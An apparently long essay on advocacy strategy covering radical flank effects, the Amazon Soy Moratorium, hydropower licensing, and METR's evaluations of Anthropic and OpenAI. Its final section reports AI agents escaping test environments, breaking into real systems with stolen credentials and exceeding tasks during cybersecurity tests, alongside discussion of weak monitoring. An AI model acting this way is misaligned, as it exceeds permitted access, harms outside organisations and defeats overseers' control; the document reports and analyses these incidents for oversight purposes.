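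Arnold disagrees with the early version of their research about what campaigners do next. His interviewees said that when they considered a partnership weak, they first tried to influence it by keeping in touch with the group involved, and campaigned more if that failed. He found no sign that they eased off.

Both accounts could be right. Arnold did not examine shared board members, and the groups he interviewed preferred to attack a weak standard or initiative rather than the partner itself. A count of protests against individual companies could miss that kind of criticism. But managers may also be more likely to remember times they fought back than campaigns they never started. Because the interviews covered only 18 groups from one country, they are more useful for explaining how a shield might work than for estimating how often it does.

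The Staples case is weak evidence for either side until someone settles whether the company's partner was Greenpeace. Baron and colleagues report that it was, but other published accounts disagree. If Greenpeace was the partner, then even a famously confrontational group failed to protect Staples from protests by Rainforest Action Network (RAN). RAN's persistence would be less surprising if the partner was a more conciliatory group.

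### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The Amazon Soy Moratorium is the strongest example of a campaign that led to effective cooperation. In 2006 Greenpeace pressured McDonald's over its role in Amazon deforestation, and by Católica Lisbon's account the company then worked with activists to establish the pact. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) also traces the pact to Greenpeace's campaign, which brought threats of boycotts and damage to companies' reputations. Soy traders agreed to stop buying or financing soy from Amazon land deforested after July 2008. Greenpeace moved from criticizing companies to working with them, as Greenpeace Brazil and WWF-Brazil became members of the pact's working group.

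The pact avoided some of the problems with Home Depot's pledge, which had left the meaning of "endangered areas" open to argument. A fixed date made it fairly easy to decide which land was eligible. The traders that took part bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, so a farmer who cleared forest had few other buyers. They also shared a system that monitored individual properties. The companies had planned the pact as temporary and renewed it for short periods until 2016, when all the parties agreed to continue it indefinitely.

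Before the pact, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon came directly from cleared forest. That share then fell almost to zero, even though the area of soy more than tripled. Farmers could expand because between 9.7 million and 15 million hectares had been cleared before the cutoff date.

These figures alone exaggerate the benefit. A farmer who plants soy on an old pasture obeys the rule, but the rancher who sold the pasture may clear forest for new grazing. Rausch and colleagues cite a better estimate from earlier research, which covers all deforestation in areas at risk of soy expansion, including land outside soy farms. By this estimate, the pact reduced deforestation there by 35%, or 1.8 million hectares, over its first ten years. Some of the pressure to clear land may have moved to other regions such as the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, but Rausch and colleagues still consider the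 pact the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever. They are not entirely disinterested, because WWF-Switzerland helped fund their work.

This is rare evidence of success on the fourth rung of the ladder. But it cannot show that pressure and cooperation made each other more effective. The estimate compares the pact with no pact, and nobody observed what the same traders would have done with only a campaign or only a partnership.

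Pressure and partnership still probably strengthened each other in the soy case. Before the campaign, traders had little reason to turn away profitable soy. Without shared rules and monitoring, the campaign might have produced only separate promises that outsiders could not check. If so, most of the benefit came from having both. The patent study found the opposite pattern, but it measured something each company could do alone. Protecting the forest required competitors to act together, and the campaign gave them all a reason to do so at once.

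### Why the traders left

Soy farmers had long objected that the pact was stricter than Brazilian law, which allows landowners in the Amazon to clear up to 20% of their property. In 2024 Mato Grosso, a leading soy state, decided to withdraw tax incentives from companies that had signed the pact. The Supreme Court first blocked the change, then allowed it to take effect in January 2026, according to Global Canopy's *Amazon Soy Moratorium*.

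Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025) reported that the farmers' lobby Aprosoja also initiated an antitrust investigation in December 2024. The investigation concerned the sharing of commercially sensitive information, according to The Dairy Site's *Brazil judge blocks suspension of Amazon soy pact*. In August 2025 the antitrust agency gave traders ten days to suspend the pact or face fines, but a federal judge soon put the order on hold.

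The traders found the tax law harder to avoid. On January 5, 2026, the trade association ABIOVE, which represents Cargill, Bunge and other large traders, announced that it was negotiating its withdrawal from the pact, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Alberta Farmer Express' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* linked the decision to the traders' wish to keep their tax benefits in Mato Grosso. ABIOVE itself said the pact had fulfilled its historic role.

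On August 12, 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled the Soy Moratorium constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it. In the same session, it upheld the state laws that penalized companies for taking part (The Brazilian Report, *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*). The Associated Press (2026) noted that ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense.

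Rausch and colleagues project that losing the pact will cause 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. They found that farmers would gain little. Only about 739,000 hectares of suitable land that owners had cleared legally after 2008 would become eligible. Soy prices had also been no lower where the pact applied than in nearby areas, which is evidence against the claim that traders had used the pact to fix prices.

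The soy pact was effective because traders followed common rules and shared monitoring, but the antitrust case showed that opponents could use these features as grounds for calling the traders a cartel. AI developers that agreed on shared limits could face the same accusation.

The traders evidently feared losing their tax benefits more than what campaigners or customers would do if they left. They left even though Greenpeace protested that this would break promises to investors and foreign markets. Rausch and colleagues think a replacement would need sustained pressure from buyers, as the original did. Most of the departing companies still have their own public commitments to reduce deforestation, but without a common system, farmers can sell soy from recently cleared land to whichever buyers check least.

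## How regulators, legislators and the public react when moderate and radical groups act together

Officials can undo what groups win from companies, as the end of the Amazon soy pact showed, or make it compulsory, so it matters how they respond when some groups negotiate while others protest. The best evidence comes from American hydropower licensing, where opposition from both kinds of group seems to have delayed projects in some states and sped them up in others. Studies of public opinion more consistently find that radical tactics damage the radicals' own standing and often give moderates a modest boost.

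### Haines and the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, in research on black civil rights organizations in the United States. To test the common belief that militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt the whole movement, he tracked how much money the organizations received from outsiders, such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. He took rising income as a sign that radicals were helping moderates, and falling income as a sign of harm.

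Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, reviewed Haines's book on the subject. Haines ranked seven civil rights organizations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and traced their income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the two most radical groups received less. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022), civil rights funding grew five to seven times, with most of the increase coming from elite white donors.

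Morgan points out that 46% of the income data behind these figures was estimated or missing. Haines also left out the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, although he argued that their growing appeal had made moderates more acceptable. Even complete data would not show why donors gave more. They may have been reacting to attacks on peaceful protesters, or backing a movement that had begun to win. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that cause and effect can also run the other way, because a group may turn to radical tactics when a moderate rival is attracting most of the support.

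### Why radicals might help or harm moderates

Radicals can help moderates by making them look more reasonable, as when one group files objections while another blocks roads. They can also help by creating a crisis that officials want to end. Officials may be able to end it by conceding less to moderates than they would have to concede to radicals, even if nobody's opinion of the moderates has improved. Haines thought this second effect explained some of the civil rights laws. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, but the laws met demands that moderate organizations had long made.

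Radical groups can harm moderate ones through guilt by association. *The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) gives the example of American anti-abortion activists who burned down clinics and so allowed politicians to discredit moderate groups too. Governments can also respond with laws that restrict everyone. According to Waging Nonviolence, disruptive protests by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain led to a British policing bill with higher potential penalties for nonviolent protesters.

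Pressure from radical groups can also make companies more willing to work with moderate ones. In the disputed Staples case, Grandy and Hiatt name EDF, not Greenpeace, as the company's partner. If they are right, Staples responded to a radical group's protests by turning to a moderate one. They also report that oil and gas firms facing both protests and congressional hearings became less likely to concede to radicals and more likely to respond to moderates.

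### Hydropower licenses

Grandy and Hiatt suspected that whether the effect is helpful or harmful depends on a regulator's discretion, meaning its freedom to decide how to interpret and apply the law. They tested this on hydroelectric facilities, which need a license from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A state can delay or block the license by refusing to certify that the facility meets the state's water quality standards, and some states give their agencies much more freedom than others to add conditions.

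The study covers 778 license applications between 1987 and 2019. Grandy and Hiatt classified protests reported in newspapers as radical tactics and formal objections filed during the public comment period as moderate ones. The demands also tended to differ. In 2016 protesters called on regulators to "breach the dams," while one formal comment asked only that a new facility protect the river's other uses.

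To measure discretion, they used an index of state laws that protect private property against regulation. The more of these laws a state has, the less room its environmental agencies have to use their own judgment. They divided the data at the median level of discretion and estimated the time to approval, t, with a model of the form

log(t) = Xβ + z.

X lists facts about the application and the state, such as the facility's size and the governor's party. β gives the effect of each one, and z is random variation. Because the model uses the logarithm of time, an effect of b multiplies the wait by e^b. The table gives the effect of facing both protests and formal objections, with days calculated from the average wait of 1,695 days.

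| Regulators' discretion | b | e^b | Change in time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.641 | 1.90 | 90% longer (about 1,526 days) |
| Narrow | −0.401 | 0.67 | 33% shorter (about 560 days) |
| All applications | 0.286 | 1.33 | No clear effect |

A study that ignored discretion would have concluded that the combination made no clear difference, because the two opposite effects partly cancel out.

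The model accounts separately for the number of protests and the number of objections, so these figures measure only the additional effect of combining them. They do not mean that a company in a state with narrow discretion got its license sooner than it would have with no opposition. In those states, formal objections slowed approval, probably because regulators had to consider them, and protests seem to have reduced that delay. In states with wide discretion, neither tactic had a clear effect without the other. By the test for complementarity, protests and objections were therefore complements under wide discretion and substitutes under narrow discretion.

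### Why discretion might matter

Grandy and Hiatt's explanation is that when an agency is free to decide, the public can blame it for the decision, and protests threaten its reputation for competence and independence. The agency can rarely give protesters what they want, which is often outright rejection. But it can satisfy the moderates, who ask for less, and hope that this will calm the protests. Without the protests, an agency with wide discretion could ignore the moderates' objections.

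An agency with little discretion can say it is only following the law, which shifts the blame to the legislators who wrote it. Those legislators have less to fear from activists, who are usually a small part of the electorate. They can also call everyone who opposes a facility an extremist, including people who only filed comments.

A second measure of discretion, the number of agencies responsible for hydropower licensing in a state, supports this account. States have from one to as many as seven, and having more makes it easier for each agency to blame the rest. The combination again delayed approval where few agencies were involved and sped it up where many were. But nobody observed regulators weighing their reputations, and states that pass many property rights laws differ from other states in other ways. Grandy and Hiatt adjusted for several of these differences, including which party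 held power and how environmentally minded the state's members of Congress were.

The combination was also rare, occurring in 1.8% of the study's 5,885 observations, or about 106, although 12% of licenses faced it at some point. Only 1,150 observations came from places with narrow discretion. If the combination was equally common there, the finding that it sped up approval rests on about 20 observations. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about 4% to 53% less time to approval, compared with 25% to 189% more time under wide discretion.

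Opponents have more time to both protest and object when an application takes ten years, which may explain part of the apparent delay. This would exaggerate the delay under wide discretion, but it could not explain why approval came sooner under narrow discretion.

The study measures delay, but regulators eventually approved 94% of the licenses. Waiting four more years can be expensive, and some companies may have changed their plans to avoid it. In an exploratory analysis, Grandy and Hiatt found that companies could reduce the risk of delay by addressing the concerns of regulators and moderate groups early. A moderate group might prefer that to a delay, since it would get some of what it asked for.

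The practical advice is to find out who can be blamed for a decision before combining tactics. For a safety group, that would include checking how much discretion any AI legislation gives the agency that enforces it.

### Experiments on public support

Officials with wide discretion care about protests partly because they care what the public thinks. Simpson and colleagues studied the public's reaction in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Every participant read about two groups in the same movement. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

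When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment and from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, which used a shorter scale. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. The first group lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it used moderate ones. Support for climate policies did not fall.

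In the experiment, radical aims made almost no difference to support for the moderate group. If this holds elsewhere, a group like PauseAI, which makes an ambitious demand but pursues it with peaceful marches, would do little to make moderate AI safety groups look more reasonable to the public. It might still help those groups by worrying companies.

The study's design favors finding that radical groups help moderate ones, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made the contrast hard to miss, and no politician or newspaper told them that the groups were really the same.

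*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) looked for losses among radicals as well as gains among moderates. Participants read invented newspaper articles about two protest groups. In some versions both groups were peaceful, in others both were violent, and in the rest one was peaceful and the other violent. The researchers could therefore compare reactions to the same peaceful or violent group when its ally was peaceful and when its ally was violent.

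The first experiment, with 485 people in the United Kingdom, concerned a university that had cut back on sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale, or 0.50 standard deviations, when its ally was violent. Support for the violent group did not fall significantly when it was compared with the peaceful one. In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. Support for the peaceful group rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while support for the violent group fell by 0.54 standard deviations.

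Dasch and colleagues thought that people who already cared about the environment might react more strongly. In the American experiment, these participants supported the peaceful group more when its ally was violent, and unsympathetic participants did not. But the difference between the two sets of participants was not statistically significant for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence that moderates gain support mainly among people who already agree with them.

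### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Experiments with invented groups cannot show whether the effect holds up under real news coverage. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a week of protests in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Before and after the protests, the polling company YouGov asked the same 1,415 people about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

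*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, an earlier account of the survey by Social Change Lab, the nonprofit that conducted it, reports that the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise alone is not good evidence that the protests increased support, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 began the day before them and could also have raised support. Comparing individuals gives better evidence, since people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, by 0.09 points for each additional point of awareness.

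This link is too small to explain most of the change in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. Taken at face value, the link accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point average increase in support, or a third. Even that may be too high, because people who followed the news closely that week could have learned about both the protests and the conference.

Social Change Lab replies that COP27 should also have made people who noticed Just Stop Oil more supportive of climate policies, but it found no such link. The relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant. There were also signs of polarization, as awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with less support for climate policies among people who did not identify with Friends of the Earth and more support among people who did. The protests may therefore have helped a moderate organization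 without helping the policies it wanted. The head of Social Change Lab co-wrote the study and also wrote the Waging Nonviolence article in favor of radical tactics.

### When the effect turns harmful

Other research also generally finds that disruption hurts the activists more than their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 and 511 people, in which disruptive climate protests alienated people from the activists but did not measurably reduce support for the wider movement. The University of Copenhagen (2025) describes experiments in which people read a news article about a blocked Danish motorway or an interrupted British snooker match. Their concern about climate change and willingness to act on it stayed the same.

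But in six other experiments, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Willer and Feinberg worked on these experiments as well as the ones with Simpson. The findings can both be true, because people may reject a cause when its only visible supporters are extreme but warm to it when they can also see a moderate alternative. If so, a movement can benefit from its radicals only if it also has well-known moderates.

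Radical groups seem more likely to harm moderate ones when the radicals are violent. Chamberlain and Madsen reached this judgment in a 2025 review, summarized in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, although they also found many studies in which radicals helped moderates. In experiments by Dasch and colleagues, fictional violent groups did not harm moderates, perhaps because nobody in the experiments had an interest in blaming the moderates.

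The University of Hamburg reports that German news coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, concentrated on extremism and criminality. Coverage of the school strike movement Fridays for Future usually mentioned its demands. Hendrik Meyer, who led the research, believes that Last Generation's effect in Germany was probably negative. He suggests that blocking cars may have offended Germans the way violence offends people elsewhere.

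### How voters and legislators respond

Election results affect legislators more directly than opinion surveys do. Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism* reports that the German Greens gained 2 to 2.5 percentage points in areas exposed to Fridays for Future protests. Earlier research cited by Dasch and colleagues found that Green parties lost votes near sites of environmental sabotage. Peaceful protest can therefore give politicians more reason to take up an issue, while sabotage can give them reason to avoid it.

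Disruptive protest can still put an issue on the agenda. After Insulate Britain blocked motorways in 2021, Parliament and the media mentioned home insulation much more often. But researchers cited by the Commons Library estimated only a 10% chance that the group brought forward a package of insulation policies by about a year, which is equivalent to speeding it up by about five weeks on average.

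The activists themselves may suffer heavily for such gains. Dozens of Just Stop Oil protesters have faced jail, according to Grist. The group ended its campaign after three years, saying it had achieved its demand for an end to new oil and gas licenses. Prison sentences could also discourage people from joining peaceful protests, which seem to win more votes.

### The US Climate Action Partnership

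The members of the US Climate Action Partnership, including EDF, hoped Congress would find it hard to reject a compromise between environmental groups and large corporations. According to Lyon's essay for Resources for the Future, they recommended mandatory measures to cut emissions from vehicles, power generation and other large sources, a carbon price that could vary between sectors, and incentives for other countries to reduce emissions.

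The companies were therefore asking for binding rules on themselves and their competitors, well beyond the voluntary changes most partnerships seek. The House passed the resulting Waxman-Markey bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

One explanation, from the political scientist Theda Skocpol's 2013 report *Naming the Problem*, is that the Partnership relied too much on bargaining among insiders. Its members expected business support to win over some Republicans, but Republican legislators had come to fear conservative activists and primary voters more than they valued these companies' approval. Environmental groups had no comparable network of supporters around the country to push back. Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign for health care reform, which combined negotiation in Washington with organizing outside it and succeeded in 2010.

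A rival explanation is that the Senate would have defeated almost any climate bill, even if supporters had organized better. They needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and several Democrats came from states that depended on coal. Unemployment was close to 10%, and the White House had put health care first.

Health care reform passed the same Senate, which suggests that not every ambitious bill was doomed. But it may have used up time and goodwill that the climate bill needed, and a carbon price would have hurt coal states much more than others. Both explanations probably contain some truth, and we can't tell from a single bill how much each one mattered.

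If Skocpol is right, the Partnership needed a broad base of ordinary supporters in many states to complement it, rather than the radical flank that Haines had in mind. Protesters who alienated those people might have hurt the bill's chances, particularly since legislators had more to fear from their opponents' voters than from activists.

### Does dealing with companies displace regulation?

The Partnership is also relevant to Lyon's warning that private politics may divert political will from regulation. Negotiating with one company could take staff time and money that a group would otherwise use to work on a bill. The public may stop demanding a law once companies have made promises. And companies may regulate themselves to prevent stricter rules, as in Egorov and Harstad's model.

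An invented example shows how large this danger has to be before groups should avoid dealing with companies. Suppose that a law would make all 100 companies in an industry adopt a safety measure, while campaigns and partnerships would persuade 10 of them. Let p be the chance of a law if groups concentrate on legislation, and d the amount by which that chance falls if they deal with companies instead. Concentrating on legislation leads an average of 100p companies to adopt the measure. Dealing with companies leads to an average of

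100(p − d) + 10(1 − p + d),

because the 10 voluntary adopters matter only if no law passes. Dealing with companies is better if d is less than (1 − p)/9. If a law has a 50% chance, groups should deal with companies only if doing so reduces that chance by less than about 5.6 percentage points. If a law has a 10% chance, dealing with companies is better unless it would destroy the chance completely.

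This fits Lyon's view that dealing directly with companies is especially valuable where political institutions are weak or opponents of environmental protection are in power. But the example assumes that a law would be enforced and would require as much as the voluntary measure. A weak law that discouraged companies from doing more would be worth less.

Lyon's warning rests on argument rather than measurement, and the Partnership is a counterexample to its simplest version. After years of working with companies, EDF joined some large corporations in asking for a law. A company that has already paid to change has a reason to want its competitors to face the same costs, as Home Depot's worries about rivals selling old-growth wood suggest. Partnerships could therefore create business support for regulation as well as reduce demand for it.

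Public politics can also push governments toward voluntary measures. Environmental groups sued federal agencies that they thought were failing to enforce the law. According to Lyon, one unintended result was that agencies and industry made more voluntary agreements, which gave the groups less scope to sue.

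## How safety groups work with AI developers, and what has come of it

Safety groups cooperate with AI developers mainly by testing their models and checking their safety claims. An evaluator such as METR can see things that an outside critic can't, much as EDF's staff did behind the counter at McDonald's. But the developer usually decides what the evaluator sees and has some control over what the evaluator publishes, which limits what the public learns.

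### How an evaluation works

Developers still decide whether to allow most outside testing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On October 15 it announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it.

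Anthropic gave a six-person METR team company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR staff had been working inside Anthropic since August 12. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. METR used most of them to analyze the data.

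The rules on publication have varied more than the rules on money. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company the Frontier Risk Report covered (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic could have blocked the entire review that METR published on October 20, 2026. Under the newer terms, it cannot veto METR's risk analysis but can remove any non-public information. METR can tell readers when Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's findings depend on it.

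Government testers also need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, but taxpayers fund them and they have more standing to publish bad news. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic later published its own analysis on the same day as a separate report from the institute, so readers could compare the two.

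That case also showed a danger in the testing itself. AISI had given the model internet access, as was its standard practice then, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic has published two reports in 2026 on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Part of the August edition covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. The company concluded that the risk was low as of July 2026, up from its previous rating of very low.

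In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. This was not reassuring, because METR based its view mainly on the models' limited capabilities. It found Anthropic's safeguards and training against misalignment much less persuasive, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

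A conclusion that risk is low because models have limited capabilities holds only until the models improve. Two weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. If weak capabilities would have kept the risk low for another year at the old pace, they would do so for six months at twice that pace and four months at three times that pace.

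METR also doubted that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk, which makes its agreement weaker evidence that the risk is low. In an invented example, a reader is 90% sure that the risk is low, and METR calls a low risk low 95% of the time but also calls a high risk low 60% of the time. A favorable verdict from METR should then lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to 6.6%. If METR missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would lower that estimate to 1.2%.

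Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. METR made small changes to it after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

The review is good evidence that a cooperative evaluator can be candid. METR criticized a company that gave it free tokens and access and could have vetoed the criticism. The timing was also awkward for Anthropic, which had filed the papers it needed to sell shares to the public, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted a week later in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic has itself been fairly open about its failings. The August report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disclosed, among other things, a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

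But a veto makes it hard to judge an evaluator by its published work, because outsiders would not see a review the company blocked. An evaluator who knows about the veto might also soften a review to get it published. METR says it kept its conclusions, which is some reassurance against such softening, but it could still have had criticisms it never wrote down.

The October review fits a pattern, as the table shows.

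| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Drafts, interviews and other private evidence | Sabotage risk from two models very low | Agreed |
| May 2026 | The report and some private material | Risk from AI automating research very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Misalignment risk low | Leaned toward agreeing, but found the evidence inadequate |
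| November 2026 | Eleven weeks of work inside the company | Risk from AI automating research low | Agreed, but thought the models might have passed an early-warning threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion every time but became more critical of the argument for it. A skeptic could say that METR criticizes details and never the conclusion, which is what matters. METR could reply that the risk was low each time. We can't tell from its reviews which explanation is right until METR reviews a model that is clearly dangerous.

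METR did check the details closely in its May review. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR also thought the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the company's report. It agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests of the model.

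### What Anthropic withheld

Evaluators sometimes see private evidence that makes a developer look worse. For the October review, METR read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and after reading them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but they had to rely on METR's judgment of how much weaker the monitoring was.

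The problem was more serious in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It found some of the deletions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

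Anthropic's reason for withholding details is serious. If AI research is accelerating, publishing a detailed explanation could accelerate it further, including at less careful companies. But the same reason would justify hiding almost anything about how Anthropic works, and withholding details also serves the company's commercial interests. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

A dispute over one number shows how a company's public report can be true but less informative than the private version. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private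 report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was true, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but most readers would have imagined a figure further below two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July.

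METR's right to report deletions helps readers decide how much to trust a conclusion. It would help more if evaluators always said whether the missing evidence made them more or less worried. Readers who learn only that Anthropic removed some evidence about its monitoring can't tell whether to think better or worse of that monitoring. METR did say which it was in October. A company has little reason to object to this on grounds of secrecy, because knowing only whether the evidence was good or bad tells its competitors almost nothing.

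Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's overall verdict depends on difficult judgments that others should be able to check. Companies also learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Anthropic's deletions may therefore have kept some useful safety lessons from its competitors along with the commercial secrets.

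### What Anthropic changed

The clearest result of METR's work with Anthropic came from the company's preparations to share records with METR, rather than from anything METR wrote. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

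The company had evidently rechecked its own records because it had to prepare for an outsider. A public campaign would have been unlikely to produce this result, since no campaigner could have known the batch existed.

METR's reviews have also led to changes in what Anthropic publishes. METR reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026, because it expected the company to revise the public text (METR (2026)). After the May review, it again expected changes to the public report. Despite these revisions, METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

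In May, METR also suggested that Anthropic report indicators that would give earlier warning of faster AI progress. By August, the private version of the company's next report contained such figures, including the one METR used in its calculation of 1.97. Anthropic might have collected them anyway, since the speed of its research matters to its business.

It is harder to identify anything that Anthropic did because of the October review. METR gained much wider access in the same month, but Amodei had promised it in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after the summer's break-ins, but it came out seven weeks before the review. A better test will be whether Anthropic's next risk report provides stronger evidence about its monitoring, the weakness that METR could see but the public could not.

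Most of these changes are on the second rung of the ladder described earlier, because they affect what Anthropic reports and whom it lets in. The larger search of transcripts comes closer to reducing risk, since a company has to notice a failure before it can fix it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from a developer's employees, so they depend on what those employees feel free to say. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of how freely employees can speak. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026, and linked them to the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

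In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not explain what information was involved.

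The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

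Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator something it needed, and a company might enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had agreed to let METR see.

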